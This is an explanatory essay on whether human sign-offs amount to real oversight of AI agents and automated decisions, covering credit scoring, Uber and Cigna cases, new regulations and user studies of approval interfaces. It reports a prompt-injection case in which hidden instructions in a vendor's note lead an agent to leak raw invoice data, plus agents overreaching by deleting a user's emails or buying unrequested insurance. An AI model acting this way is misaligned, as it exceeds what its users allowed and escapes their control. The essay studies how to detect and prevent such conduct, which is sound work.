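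An agent can give different results for the same request, so a single changed booking may be chance. For all of these tests, the investigator has to run each version many times and compare how often each hotel comes up. The tests therefore show how a process usually works, but they can't establish with certainty what determined a particular booking in March.

### The hotel booking in bits

Information theory offers a way to put a number on each step. A bit is the amount of information needed to halve a set of equally likely options, so a step that narrows the options removes

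log₂(options before ÷ options after) bits

The manager's price limit cut 240 hotels to 32, which is log₂(7.5), or 2.9 bits. The agent cut 32 to 1, which is 5.0 bits:

| Step | Hotels before and after | Bits | Who took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price limit | 240 to 32 | 2.9 | The manager |
| Distance limit | 32 to 11 | 1.5 | The agent |
| Noise limit | 11 to 3 | 1.9 | The agent |
| Final pick | 3 to 1 | 1.6 | The agent |

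By this count, the manager did 37 percent of the narrowing and the agent 63 percent. Her limit removed 208 hotels and the agent removed only 31, but bits measure proportions, and the agent cut the remaining hotels from 32 to one.

Her confirmation needs a different formula because it doesn't narrow a list. If a reviewer says yes with probability *p*, her answer carries on average at most

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits

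A manager's yes-or-no answer can carry up to 1 bit of information if she approves half of all proposals. If she approves 97 in 100, as users of Claude Code do at permission prompts, her answer carries at most 0.19 bits, because we could nearly always have predicted it. It may carry less, since her refusals may have nothing to do with the proposals. If she refuses three in a hundred at random, the upper limit is still 0.19 bits, but her answers carry no information about which proposals were bad.

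These numbers are seriously limited because the formula treats all 240 hotels as equally likely, although nobody would send a business traveller to some of them. If 120 of the hotels above her price limit were luxury resorts that no agent would have proposed, her limit narrowed the choice from 120 hotels to 32 and removed only 1.9 bits of uncertainty. *Measuring causal specificity*, by Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, makes the general point that we can't measure how specific a cause is without a probability for each of its possible states.

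The order of the steps also matters. Suppose 55 of the 240 hotels are within a kilometre, and the manager can afford 11 of those. If the agent applies the distance limit first, the price limit then narrows 55 hotels to 11 and removes 2.3 bits instead of 2.9. The manager would get less credit, even though her instruction and the result were the same.

The number of bits also doesn't measure the stakes of a choice. Choosing between a flexible and a non-refundable rate counts as only 1 bit, but it could cost the manager the whole price of the room. The agent's choice among 32 hotels would still count as 5 bits if the hotels were practically identical.

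Finally, the count leaves out the manager's influence when the agent follows preferences it already knows. If she told the agent on earlier trips that she never walks more than a kilometre, the distance limit is largely hers, but the table still lists those 1.5 bits under the agent.

*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) avoids this problem by measuring how much easier the output is to predict once we know what the human typed:

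φ = *I*(*x*, *y*) ÷ *I*(*y*)

Here *I*(*y*) is the information in the output, and *I*(*x*, *y*) is the part of it that the human's input accounts for. If her request leaves 32 hotels equally likely out of 240, φ is 2.9 ÷ 7.9, or 37 percent again. But if the agent always books the same hotel for that request, the result is perfectly predictable from her words and φ is 100 percent. She would get full credit for an interpretation of "near" that she never saw, because the agent applies it consistently.

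*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) instead measures what the human adds once we know everything about the automation. It divides the remaining uncertainty about the outcome by the total uncertainty. Suppose that, over many bookings, the agent proposes each of the 240 hotels equally often and people approve 97 percent of the proposals. Once we know the proposal, only 0.19 of about 7.9 bits of uncertainty remain, so the human share is roughly 2.5 percent. People's price limits don't count here because the agent's proposals already reflect them. The method also assumes a stable long-run pattern, so it can't divide responsibility for a single booking.

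The human share of nearly the same process can therefore be 2.5, 37 or 100 percent. A claim that a person contributed some percentage of a decision means little without the formula and the list of options used to calculate it.

### What each measure can show

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Gate or veto | Whether the process needed the person's step | Whether the person judged anything |
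| Attribution of decisions in a session | How planning and execution decisions divide between user and agent | How much each decision mattered, or which options nobody noticed |
| CoTrace | Who stated each requirement and what prompted it | Choices the agent made without mentioning them |
| People's own accounts | How far they felt in charge | Which choices they settled |
| Changing the human's reasons | Whether the outcome responds to them | What settled a choice between equally good options |
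| Replacing the reviewer | How often the reviewer changes the outcome | Whether a reviewer who agreed had thought about it |
| Replacing the model | Whether the choice depended on the model | Habits that the models share |
| Planting errors | The catch rate for errors of that kind | The catch rate for the agent's own errors, if they are harder to spot |
| Bits | How far each step narrowed the options | What was at stake, or whose preferences the agent followed |

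## When a sign-off supports a claim of human oversight

Companies often answer worries about an AI system by pointing out that a human approves its decisions. This is an oversight claim, a statement by a developer, deployer or authority that humans control what a system decides. The evidence is usually a record that somebody signed off, and people use such records to support four different claims:

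- Presence: a human was present.
- Veto: a human could have stopped it.
- Gate: nothing would have happened without a human.
- Judgment: a human's judgment settled the choice.

The claims are listed from weak to strong, and a company can prove a weak claim while its customers believe a strong one. In the hotel case, the manager's click supports the gate claim for the booking but not the judgment claim for the refund terms, because she didn't know they were open.

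A strong claim can also be true when a weaker one is false. Suppose an office requires a clerk to click on every case but disciplines anyone who refuses one. Nothing happens without the clerk, yet the clerk has no real power to stop anything. And the engineers who worked out an airliner's landing speeds settled a choice for crews they never met, without being in the cockpit. So each claim needs its own evidence:

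| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What can make it false despite a recorded approval |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | A login or signature tied to this particular decision | Software that approves in the person's name |
| Veto | Proof that the person saw the proposal in time, could recognise a problem, had authority to refuse and had a control that worked | An action that finishes before anyone can react |
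| Gate | The system's settings at the time, and a test in which nobody approves and nothing happens | A standing permission, or a time limit after which the system goes ahead |
| Judgment | What the person knew about the alternatives, and signs that a different judgment would have changed the result | An approver who never learned that the choice was open |

The gate claim is the easiest to test, because someone can withhold approval for an afternoon and see whether anything goes through. For the veto claim, the share of planted errors that reviewers catch is far better evidence than the existence of a stop button. The judgment claim is the hardest to prove, and most of the legal disputes are about how much proof of it a company must offer.

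### When a credit score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on explicit consent. A company that puts a person at the end of the process can argue that Article 22 doesn't apply at all, which gives the parties reason to litigate what that person contributed to the decision.

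The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked the agency to tell her what data it held and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

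A court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether SCHUFA's production of a credit score could already be an automated decision. To qualify, there must be a decision that rests solely on automated processing and affects the person legally or in a similarly significant way. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating someone's creditworthiness as a probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. On the score's effect, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer's loan application when the score is too low. The judges concluded that where the score plays "a determining role" in granting credit, producing it is itself the decision.

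They also gave a practical reason. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have a right to an explanation but no way to get one. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give her one because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score.

Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22. The court's reasoning resembles a trace of the hotel booking, because it looks for the step at which the alternatives disappeared instead of asking who acted last. It also has the same limits. The judges gave no percentage above which a score becomes determining. Their finding covers only refusals, so bank staff could still use real judgment on applicants with high scores even if a low score settles nearly every refusal. And "almost all" describes a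 banker who never thinks as well as one who thinks carefully and finds the score convincing. The difference hardly matters to the applicant, who doesn't get the loan in either case, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to know whether the banker is worth employing as a safeguard.

The ruling could apply well beyond credit. An employer's agent might rank 400 job applicants for a manager who reads the first ten files. She may choose carefully among those ten, but for the other 390 the ranking was plausibly the decision, and her signature on the hiring form is not evidence that she reviewed them.

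### Uber's two reviewers

In April 2023, eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to assess human reviewers directly. Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber argued that software flagged possible fraud using dozens of rules, and then two members of its risk team took the final step. It said its internal protocols required these employees to examine other facts and circumstances as well as the software's output.

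The court held that Uber had dismissed three of the four drivers by solely automated means, despite an arrangement that was strong on paper, with two people and a written duty to look further. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. The reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the words quoted by Fountain Court Chambers (2023), whose author had advised the drivers' lawyer. The appeal judges overturned a lower court's finding that had accepted Uber's argument about human reviewers.

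The remaining driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed this driver in person before the deactivation, and nobody disputed this, so the court found it plausible enough that a human had really intervened.

Uber lost because it couldn't show what its two employees had contributed to the dismissals. The presence and gate claims may both have been true, since the court did not need to find that the employees were absent or that the software could have dismissed drivers without them. The interview was better evidence because it gave a person at Uber a chance to learn information the software didn't have. It was still weak evidence, because an interviewer may have already decided before the interview.

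The judgment also gave companies an incentive, against the drivers' interests, to exaggerate what their reviewers do, because real human involvement can release a company from a duty to explain. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, an article in a Dutch law journal, Metikoš (2023) explains that the court limited the GDPR's right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. If a human takes the final decision and an algorithm played a crucial part, the person affected may get no explanation of the algorithm. Austria's data protection authority had read the same provision more broadly in 2020, and Metikoš prefers that reading. The SCHUFA judgment later narrowed this gap for cases in which an earlier score plays a determining role, but the incentive to exaggerate remains.

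The drivers did not get their explanation quickly after they won. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU, an Amsterdam court found in October 2023 that Uber had still not provided meaningful information about two of the dismissals. The court added a penalty of €4,000 for each further day of delay.

In a newer collective claim, Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation argues that Uber breaches Article 22 by letting software set drivers' pay for each ride and decide who gets which ride, without human review. These are allegations, not court findings, but they show why a claim of human oversight has to name the decision it covers. Showing that two employees review dismissals does not establish that anyone reviews pay.

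### What the current rules require of a reviewer

European guidance on the GDPR, as Metikoš summarizes it, requires the reviewer to have both the authority and the competence to change the decision, so a symbolic intervention is not enough. Newer rules in the European Union, the United Kingdom and California define the reviewer's role in different ways.

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or assessing credit, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. For remote biometric identification, such as matching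 a face in a crowd, the deployer generally may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it.

The general requirement corresponds to the veto claim, and only the biometric rule creates a gate. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* draws a similar distinction between the GDPR, which is widely read as requiring a human within the decision process, and Article 14, which requires someone outside that process who can correct it and is prepared to do so. A company could therefore satisfy Article 14 with a system that decides thousands of cases by itself, as long as its overseers could notice and reverse a bad decision.

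Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation came into force on 27 July, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For other high-risk systems, the date is in 2028. A company that says in late 2026 that its hiring software meets Article 14 is describing preparation for a duty it doesn't yet have.

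The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new provisions have applied since February 2026. A decision counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" any further, but ministers can make regulations about which cases qualify. Companies can automate most significant decisions if they provide safeguards, including a chance to contest the result and to get a human to intervene. If a reviewer's involvement wasn't meaningful, the decision is therefore usually still lawful, but the company must provide these safeguards.

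California's privacy regulations are the most specific. Their rules on automated technology apply when it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing, jobs or healthcare. To count as involved, a human must know how to interpret the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The regulations took effect in January 2026, but businesses already using automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with these rules.

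| Rule | What it requires of the human | Nearest claim | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Involvement that is more than symbolic, by someone able and allowed to change the decision | Judgment | In force |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The ability to understand, override and stop the system | Veto | Applies from December 2027 or 2028 |
| UK data protection law | "Meaningful" involvement, considering the role of profiling | Judgment | In force |
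| California privacy regulations | Knowledge, analysis of the output and other information, and authority | Judgment | Full compliance by January 2027 |

These rules set conditions under which the reviewer could have exercised judgment, and California's comes closest to also requiring that she did. None requires proof that her judgment changed the result, which is sensible because a good reviewer of a good system will seldom change anything. The manager in the hotel case would struggle under rules like these if she had been approving a decision about somebody's job. She had the authority to refuse, but she looked at one proposal and no other information.

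### Cigna's doctors

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. The article describes PxDx, a system that the American health insurer uses to check the code for a test or procedure against a list of diagnoses for which it will pay. When the two don't match, the claim goes to a Cigna doctor, who can sign off on denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

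According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, compared with 5,000 hours if they had spent one minute per case. One doctor denied around 60,000 claims in one month, which would take 20 hours at the average pace.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx is simple technology that checks codes on common, low-cost procedures and helps the company pay doctors faster. It also said nobody goes without care, because the review happens after treatment. Patients and their doctors could also resubmit a claim or appeal.

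On the reported facts, Cigna could truthfully say that a doctor was present and signed every denial. The doctors could presumably have pulled an insurance claim out of a batch, though it is hard to see why they would have. The assertion that a doctor judged each patient's case fails, because no doctor can weigh a medical history in 1.2 seconds without opening the file.

However, whoever drew up the list did weigh reasons when deciding which diagnoses justify which tests, and a careful list might well produce better decisions than hurried doctors. If the mismatch is only a coding error, it may need no clinical judgment at all. This is the best part of Cigna's reply, but it supports a different oversight claim, that experts wrote a rule and software applies it. A patient who reads that a medical director decided her case would not expect that. If she knew a rule had decided it, she would need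 to challenge the rule in her appeal instead of supplying more facts about herself.

That difference became central to *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, which patients filed in a California federal court in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims but let others proceed, including the argument that Cigna had left decisions on medical necessity to an algorithm when the plan's terms assigned them to a medical director. The ruling decided only whether the case could continue, not whether the allegations are true.

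State legislators responded too. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues must make that determination. Arizona regulates the doctor's review in more detail. Since July 2026, a medical director there has had to review each such denial individually, use independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

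Arizona's wording would rule out signing fifty unopened files at once, but enforcing it is harder. A regulator can use timestamps to show that a review was too short to be real, but a long review time is weak evidence of a real one, since a doctor can leave a file open without reading it. Better evidence would be whether doctors reach different conclusions about patients with the same codes but different histories.

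### What figures and principles about agents support

Makers of AI agents offer evidence of oversight on a much larger scale. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic estimated that 73 percent of tool calls (single actions by an agent) "appear to have a human in the loop in some way". To make the estimate, Anthropic had its Claude model classify 998,481 calls that customers made through the company's programming interface, using the context of each call.

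At face value, a human was present in some way for about 729,000 of those calls. But this figure supports little more than the claim that a human was present, and it supports even that only weakly. Anthropic's manual checks found that Claude was nearly always right when it said that no human was involved but sometimes saw involvement where there was none. A transcript can contain a person's words without that person steering anything, for instance when an agent is moderating a user's message. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The estimates can also miss human involvement, since a customer may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't observe it.

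The phrase "in some way" covers both a person who approves every action and a person who typed one request an hour earlier. Anthropic also estimated that 80 percent of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, but these safeguards include restricted permissions as well as human approval, and a restriction can work with nobody watching. Neither figure measures how many people could have stopped an action in time.

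An average can also be a poor guide to the actions that matter most. Anthropic classed only 0.8 percent of the calls as irreversible, or roughly 8,000 in the sample. Since 27 percent of the calls had no apparent human involvement, the published totals allow for all 8,000 to be among them, or none. A claim that humans oversee dangerous actions would need to rest on the share of those actions that a human approved. Also, because Anthropic sampled individual calls, an agent that makes 1,000 small edits counts a thousand times as much as one that makes a single payment.

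The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a different sort of document. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries produced it, and its companion report on agents recommends ten principles for managing their risks. The principle on human oversight starts by conceding that people can't approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It calls instead for human decisions at defined points, which developers and deployers should choose according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. It accepts several forms of oversight, and they support different claims about any one action:

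| Form of oversight | Strongest claim it can support by itself |
|---|---|
| Approval before the action | Gate |
| Live monitoring | Veto, if the person has time to react |
| Review in batches before the results take effect | Gate or veto, depending on whether release needs a sign-off |
| Review in batches afterwards | None for that action, though it may improve later ones |
| Oversight with the help of another AI system | Depends on what still reaches a person, and when |

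*Constitutive vs. Corrective* treats batch review before release as live control with a delay, because the reviewer can still prevent the result. A review after release can only change how the system behaves next time. Cigna's doctors signed before the denials took effect, so their procedure would count as live control, but signing first did not make them read the files. The form of oversight determines which claims are possible, but somebody still has to check whether they are true.

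Another of the ten principles requires that operators be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any time, through controls that the agent can't tamper with. A veto needs these controls, but they aren't enough if the operator isn't paying attention, and the companion report cites several companies' warnings about approval fatigue.

The report also proposes graduated autonomy, in which deployers relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. A long run of approvals would be weak evidence of reliability. The report asks developers to base such changes on data about the agent's performance, but this avoids the problem only if someone measured that performance independently of the approvals.

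All of this is advice. A company that says it follows the Singapore Consensus is making a new claim about oversight, which it would have to support with evidence about its own agents and staff.

### Blame without control

Critics argue that "human in the loop" misleads people even when it is literally true. Wilson and colleagues point out that the phrase began with machines whose sensors sent information to an operator, whose instructions then went back to the machine. An AI system that recommends refusing a loan has no such return path. They also quote the legal scholar Ben Green, who argues that policies requiring human oversight let government agencies "adopt flawed algorithms" and escape accountability for the harm.

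Part of Wilson and colleagues' case is that people may not make good safeguards. They cite a survey of more than a hundred studies, which found that humans and AI together did significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Performance fell on decision tasks in particular. Combining the two helped when the human was better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better, so a reviewer who helps today may do harm once the system improves. But a reviewer who slightly lowers accuracy on ordinary cases could still be worth having if she prevents a rare disaster.

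Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, also criticizes research on oversight for concentrating on the professional who uses the system, such as the judge or the recruiter, and paying less attention to the person whose life the decision affects. Even a thoughtful reviewer may leave that person with no chance to question how the system described her. The Uber interview gave the driver a hearing, so it mattered for more than what it showed about the reviewers.

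A human approver who has little control may still get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technological system and the organization behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly an aircraft whose behaviour they misread. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, although automation had shaped both the emergency and the pilots' skills.

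A 2018 crash in Arizona is less clear-cut. One of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. She could override the car but wasn't watching, so she was partly to blame. But investigators also criticized Uber, which had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving and cut the crew from two people to one. The driver had made neither decision, and together they left her attention as the last protection.

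The obvious defence of sign-offs is that a named approver is better than none. Someone harmed by the decision knows whom to ask, and the approver has a reason to be careful because her name is on it. She can also refuse, and a single refusal in a thousand may justify the arrangement. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* adds that a person who watches and deliberately lets a system continue plays an active part even though she changes nothing, because she vouches for the result and would have prevented a bad one.

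This defence is right about approvers who have time, information and authority. An organization that removed all its sign-offs because some were meaningless would lose the good ones too. But the benefits depend on the same facts as the veto and judgment claims. A doctor with 1.2 seconds per case can't vouch for anything, and making her personally liable wouldn't give her more time. She could protect herself only by refusing to sign, and she may lose her job for that. Her signature would also give a patient the name of someone who can't explain the denial, while the people who wrote the list, who can explain it, stay anonymous.

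Accountability therefore has to be assigned separately for each choice. Suppose the conference moves by a week, and the manager's finance department asks who approved a non-refundable room and finds her name on the record. It would be fair to ask her why she never mentioned refunds in her instructions, but not to blame her for the switch, because the agent made it after her last chance to refuse.

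## Ways to bring open choices back to the human

If an agent asked its user about every open choice, she might as well do the task herself. A comparison of expected costs shows when a question is worth asking. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's best guess is right, *L* the loss if it is wrong, *q* the chance that the user's answer corrects a wrong guess, and *c* the cost of interrupting her. Going ahead without asking has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*. Asking removes the fraction *q* of that loss but adds *c*, so the agent should ask when

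*q*(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*

Suppose the flexible hotel rate sells out and the agent is 90 percent sure that the manager would accept the non-refundable room. A wrong guess would cost her 150 euros, and she minds an interruption as much as losing 5 euros. If her answer would always correct a wrong guess (*q* = 1), asking saves her 15 euros on average, which is more than 5, so the agent should ask. If she is boarding a plane and would correct only one wrong guess in five (*q* = 0.2), asking saves 3 euros on average and isn't worth the interruption. Asking is worthwhile when she would correct more than one wrong guess in three.

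A low *q* doesn't make it safe to go ahead. If a wrong guess would cost 15,000 euros, the same distracted manager's answer would save 300 euros on average, so the agent should certainly ask. But an expected loss of 1,200 euros would remain, so it would be better to find an option she can reverse.

The rule also assumes that an answer never turns a right guess into a wrong one. If the manager overturned one right guess in ten, and each mistake cost the same 150 euros, she would lose 13.50 euros on average, which would cancel nearly all the benefit of asking. In a study by He and colleagues, correct plans did get worse when people could edit them. An agent that never notices a choice also won't estimate *p* at all. Designers have therefore worked on finding open choices as well as getting better answers.

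### Decisions as editable objects

When a plan discloses a choice in the middle of a long paragraph, readers can easily miss it. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2026) presents Aporia, a code editor extension that gives each decision its own entry. Aporia asks the programmer yes-or-no questions about the software she wants, five at a time. Each question comes with reasons for either answer and links to the relevant code. Her answers go into a list called the Decision Bank, where she can change or revoke them and add decisions that Aporia didn't ask about. Aporia also writes a set of tests for each decision and runs them when it builds the software.

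In the paper's example, a programmer named Nikos is building a conference submission system and wants to restrict who can see what. Aporia asks whether to hide reviewers' identities from authors. The question reminds him that he also wants to hide authors' identities from reviewers, so he answers yes and adds a comment. An ordinary planning agent could have put the one-way rule into its plan, and he could have approved the plan without realising there was a choice.

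The example also shows that whoever writes the questions strongly influences which choices reach the human. If Nikos had clicked yes without commenting, the Decision Bank would have recorded his answer correctly, but he still would not have decided whether reviewers may know the authors. Like Morae, the browser agent that pauses when several options fit a request, Aporia can ask only about choices it detects.

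Kasibatla and colleagues had 14 programmers add features to existing software with Aporia and with an ordinary planning agent. With Aporia, the programmers' understanding matched the finished code more closely. The sample was small, but the result is valuable because developers who used Waypoint, which labels the assumptions in a plan, scored no better on a short quiz about their understanding. Questions worked best when they referred to the existing code and matched what the programmer was already thinking about. Programmers also needed ways to revisit decisions, since they could not foresee everything at the start.

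The tests can also miss mistakes, because Aporia writes both the tests and the code. If it misinterprets a decision, the same mistake can appear in both and every test will pass. A programmer can guard against this by reading the short summary above each test. This works well for a question with a definite answer, such as who may see a paper, but somebody would have to decide how to measure "quiet" before it could be tested.

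### Reviewing choices before and after the work

Asking some questions before the work and the rest in a final review, as in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, works only if something finds the open choices in what may be hours of activity. In the October 2026 system, a language model acting as a monitor reads the record of the work to find them.

An ordinary program first sorts the record. It connects each user demand with the agent's actions and response, and groups related activities. Each item keeps a link to the original message or tool result. The monitor then lists the choices the user should check and cites the evidence. In a data analysis, for example, it might report that the agent dropped incomplete records, which changes the population the results describe.

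The researchers tested monitors in three ways. They deleted requirements from the description of a finished program, to see whether a monitor would notice behaviour that the remaining text didn't call for. They changed five documented behaviours in a program without causing its existing tests to fail. They also cut off the records of 100 real coding sessions just before the user objected to something the agent had done, so the monitor had to anticipate the objection.

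On the real sessions, eight models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 at identifying the choice from the raw record, and between 0.28 and 0.52 from the sorted one. Sorting helped seven of the eight, and Claude Sonnet 5 gained the most, from 0.38 to 0.48. With scores this modest, a short list of flagged choices doesn't prove that the agent made no others. The real sessions also include only choices that users noticed and disliked. The deleted requirements help fill that gap because the researchers knew what was missing whether or not any user had complained.

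Saving questions for the end of a task reduces interruptions, but it suits only choices that the user can undo. An agent can wait to ask whether to include incomplete records in an analysis, because it can repeat the analysis, but it should ask before booking a non-refundable room.

### Showing what an action would complete

An action can look harmless when the problem arose several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and nothing in the file's name suggests a problem. She can't tell that sending the report breaks her own rule unless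 she knows how the agent made it.

Their interface shows the user's original restriction at the top and the exact pending action below it. It also states the combined effect, beginning "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", and links this to the recorded steps behind it. The user still has to compare the effect with her restriction, because the interface gives no verdict. The information comes from software that records the agent's tool calls, so a misleading account from the agent can't change it. Each new file's record includes the history of everything the agent read to make it.

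In November 2026, Hossain and colleagues reported a test with 80 unpaid volunteers, who made 960 decisions. Each person used one of four interfaces to judge six dangerous and six harmless requests:

| What the reviewer saw | Dangerous requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
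| Those details, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The catch rate rose from 45 percent with the first interface to 76 percent with the last. Nearly three quarters of that improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After statistical adjustment, the unsafe approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the last interface than with the log, with a plausible range from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 dangerous requests with either interface.

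Half the requests in this test were dangerous, a far higher share than in ordinary use. Suppose the same rates held for 10,000 requests of which 10 were dangerous. Reviewers using the last interface would catch about three more dangerous requests than those using the short description, but they would also refuse about 580 more harmless ones and spend roughly 47 more hours reading. That could still be worthwhile for bank transfers, but hardly for every file an agent opens. Reviewers would probably also become less attentive after seeing hundreds of harmless requests.

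The monitor behind the interface can also block actions without asking anyone. In a separate test, one agent carried out unsafe actions in 52 of 120 runs when the software approved everything. When the software blocked whatever the monitor flagged or couldn't assess, that number fell to 6, and the agent completed 100 of 120 harmless runs, down from 104. So when a restriction is clear enough for software to check, blocking the action may protect the user better than asking for approval. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the cases the monitor can't assess, with a clear statement of what is missing.

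### Rules that users write in advance

A rule could spare the user from answering the same question every day if software enforces it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but the agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway.

In August 2026, Yan tested enforced rules in a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses and planned analyses recorded before the data were collected. The 113 participants had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of email, travel and errands, in which the agent attempted 18 actions. The assigned task required 11 of them, and the other 7 were overreach, such as buying travel insurance for 12 dollars or reading private messages.

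One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model automatically allowed eight of the required actions and passed the other ten, including every action that overreached, to the participant. The third group first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

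| Result | Approved every action | Automated review | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the agent asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved every action (95 percent confidence interval, 8.1 to 32.1 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some of the rule writers later, without random assignment, but that doesn't explain the result, because among the participants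 in the original random assignment, the rule writers blocked 25.0 points less than those who approved every action.

Participants chose "ask", which left the decision for later, for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 rule writers faced 245 overreach actions in total. The "never" rules blocked 31 of these and the "allow" rules let 15 through. The "ask" rules sent the remaining 199 back to the participants, who approved 133. If they had approved those 199 at the same rate as the group asked to approve every action, they would have blocked about 61 percent of all overreach, slightly more than that group did. The rule writers therefore blocked less overreach almost entirely because they approved more of it when the agent asked.

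It is unclear why the rule writers said yes so often. Having fewer prompts can't be the whole reason, because the automated-review group saw about as few and approved less. Some cautious people had chosen "never" and so didn't see certain prompts, which would raise the approval rate among those who did. But this can't explain why the rule writers blocked less in total, since the total includes what the "never" rules blocked. Perhaps people who had written a rule felt that they had already dealt with the risk. Testing this guess would take an experiment that asked people for their reasons or varied when they wrote the rules.

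Some of the approvals may have been sensible. Participants approved 24 of 56 overreach actions after answering "never" to a similar example before the task, and they may have changed their minds when they saw the details. The experiment defines overreach by the assigned task, so an approval counts as a failure even if the person wanted the insurance. The agent asked 31 rule writers whether it could call the airport to confirm a flight, and all of them let it. Nobody's money or messages were at risk, which may have made people more relaxed.

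The result is a reason for caution about "ask" rules more than about rules in general. A "never" rule settled every action it covered, although these rules also blocked 11 actions that the task required. For private information, "never" would have stopped all the overreach without blocking anything the task needed, yet 23 of the 35 rule writers chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". They could not know what requests would come, so keeping the decision open must have seemed prudent.

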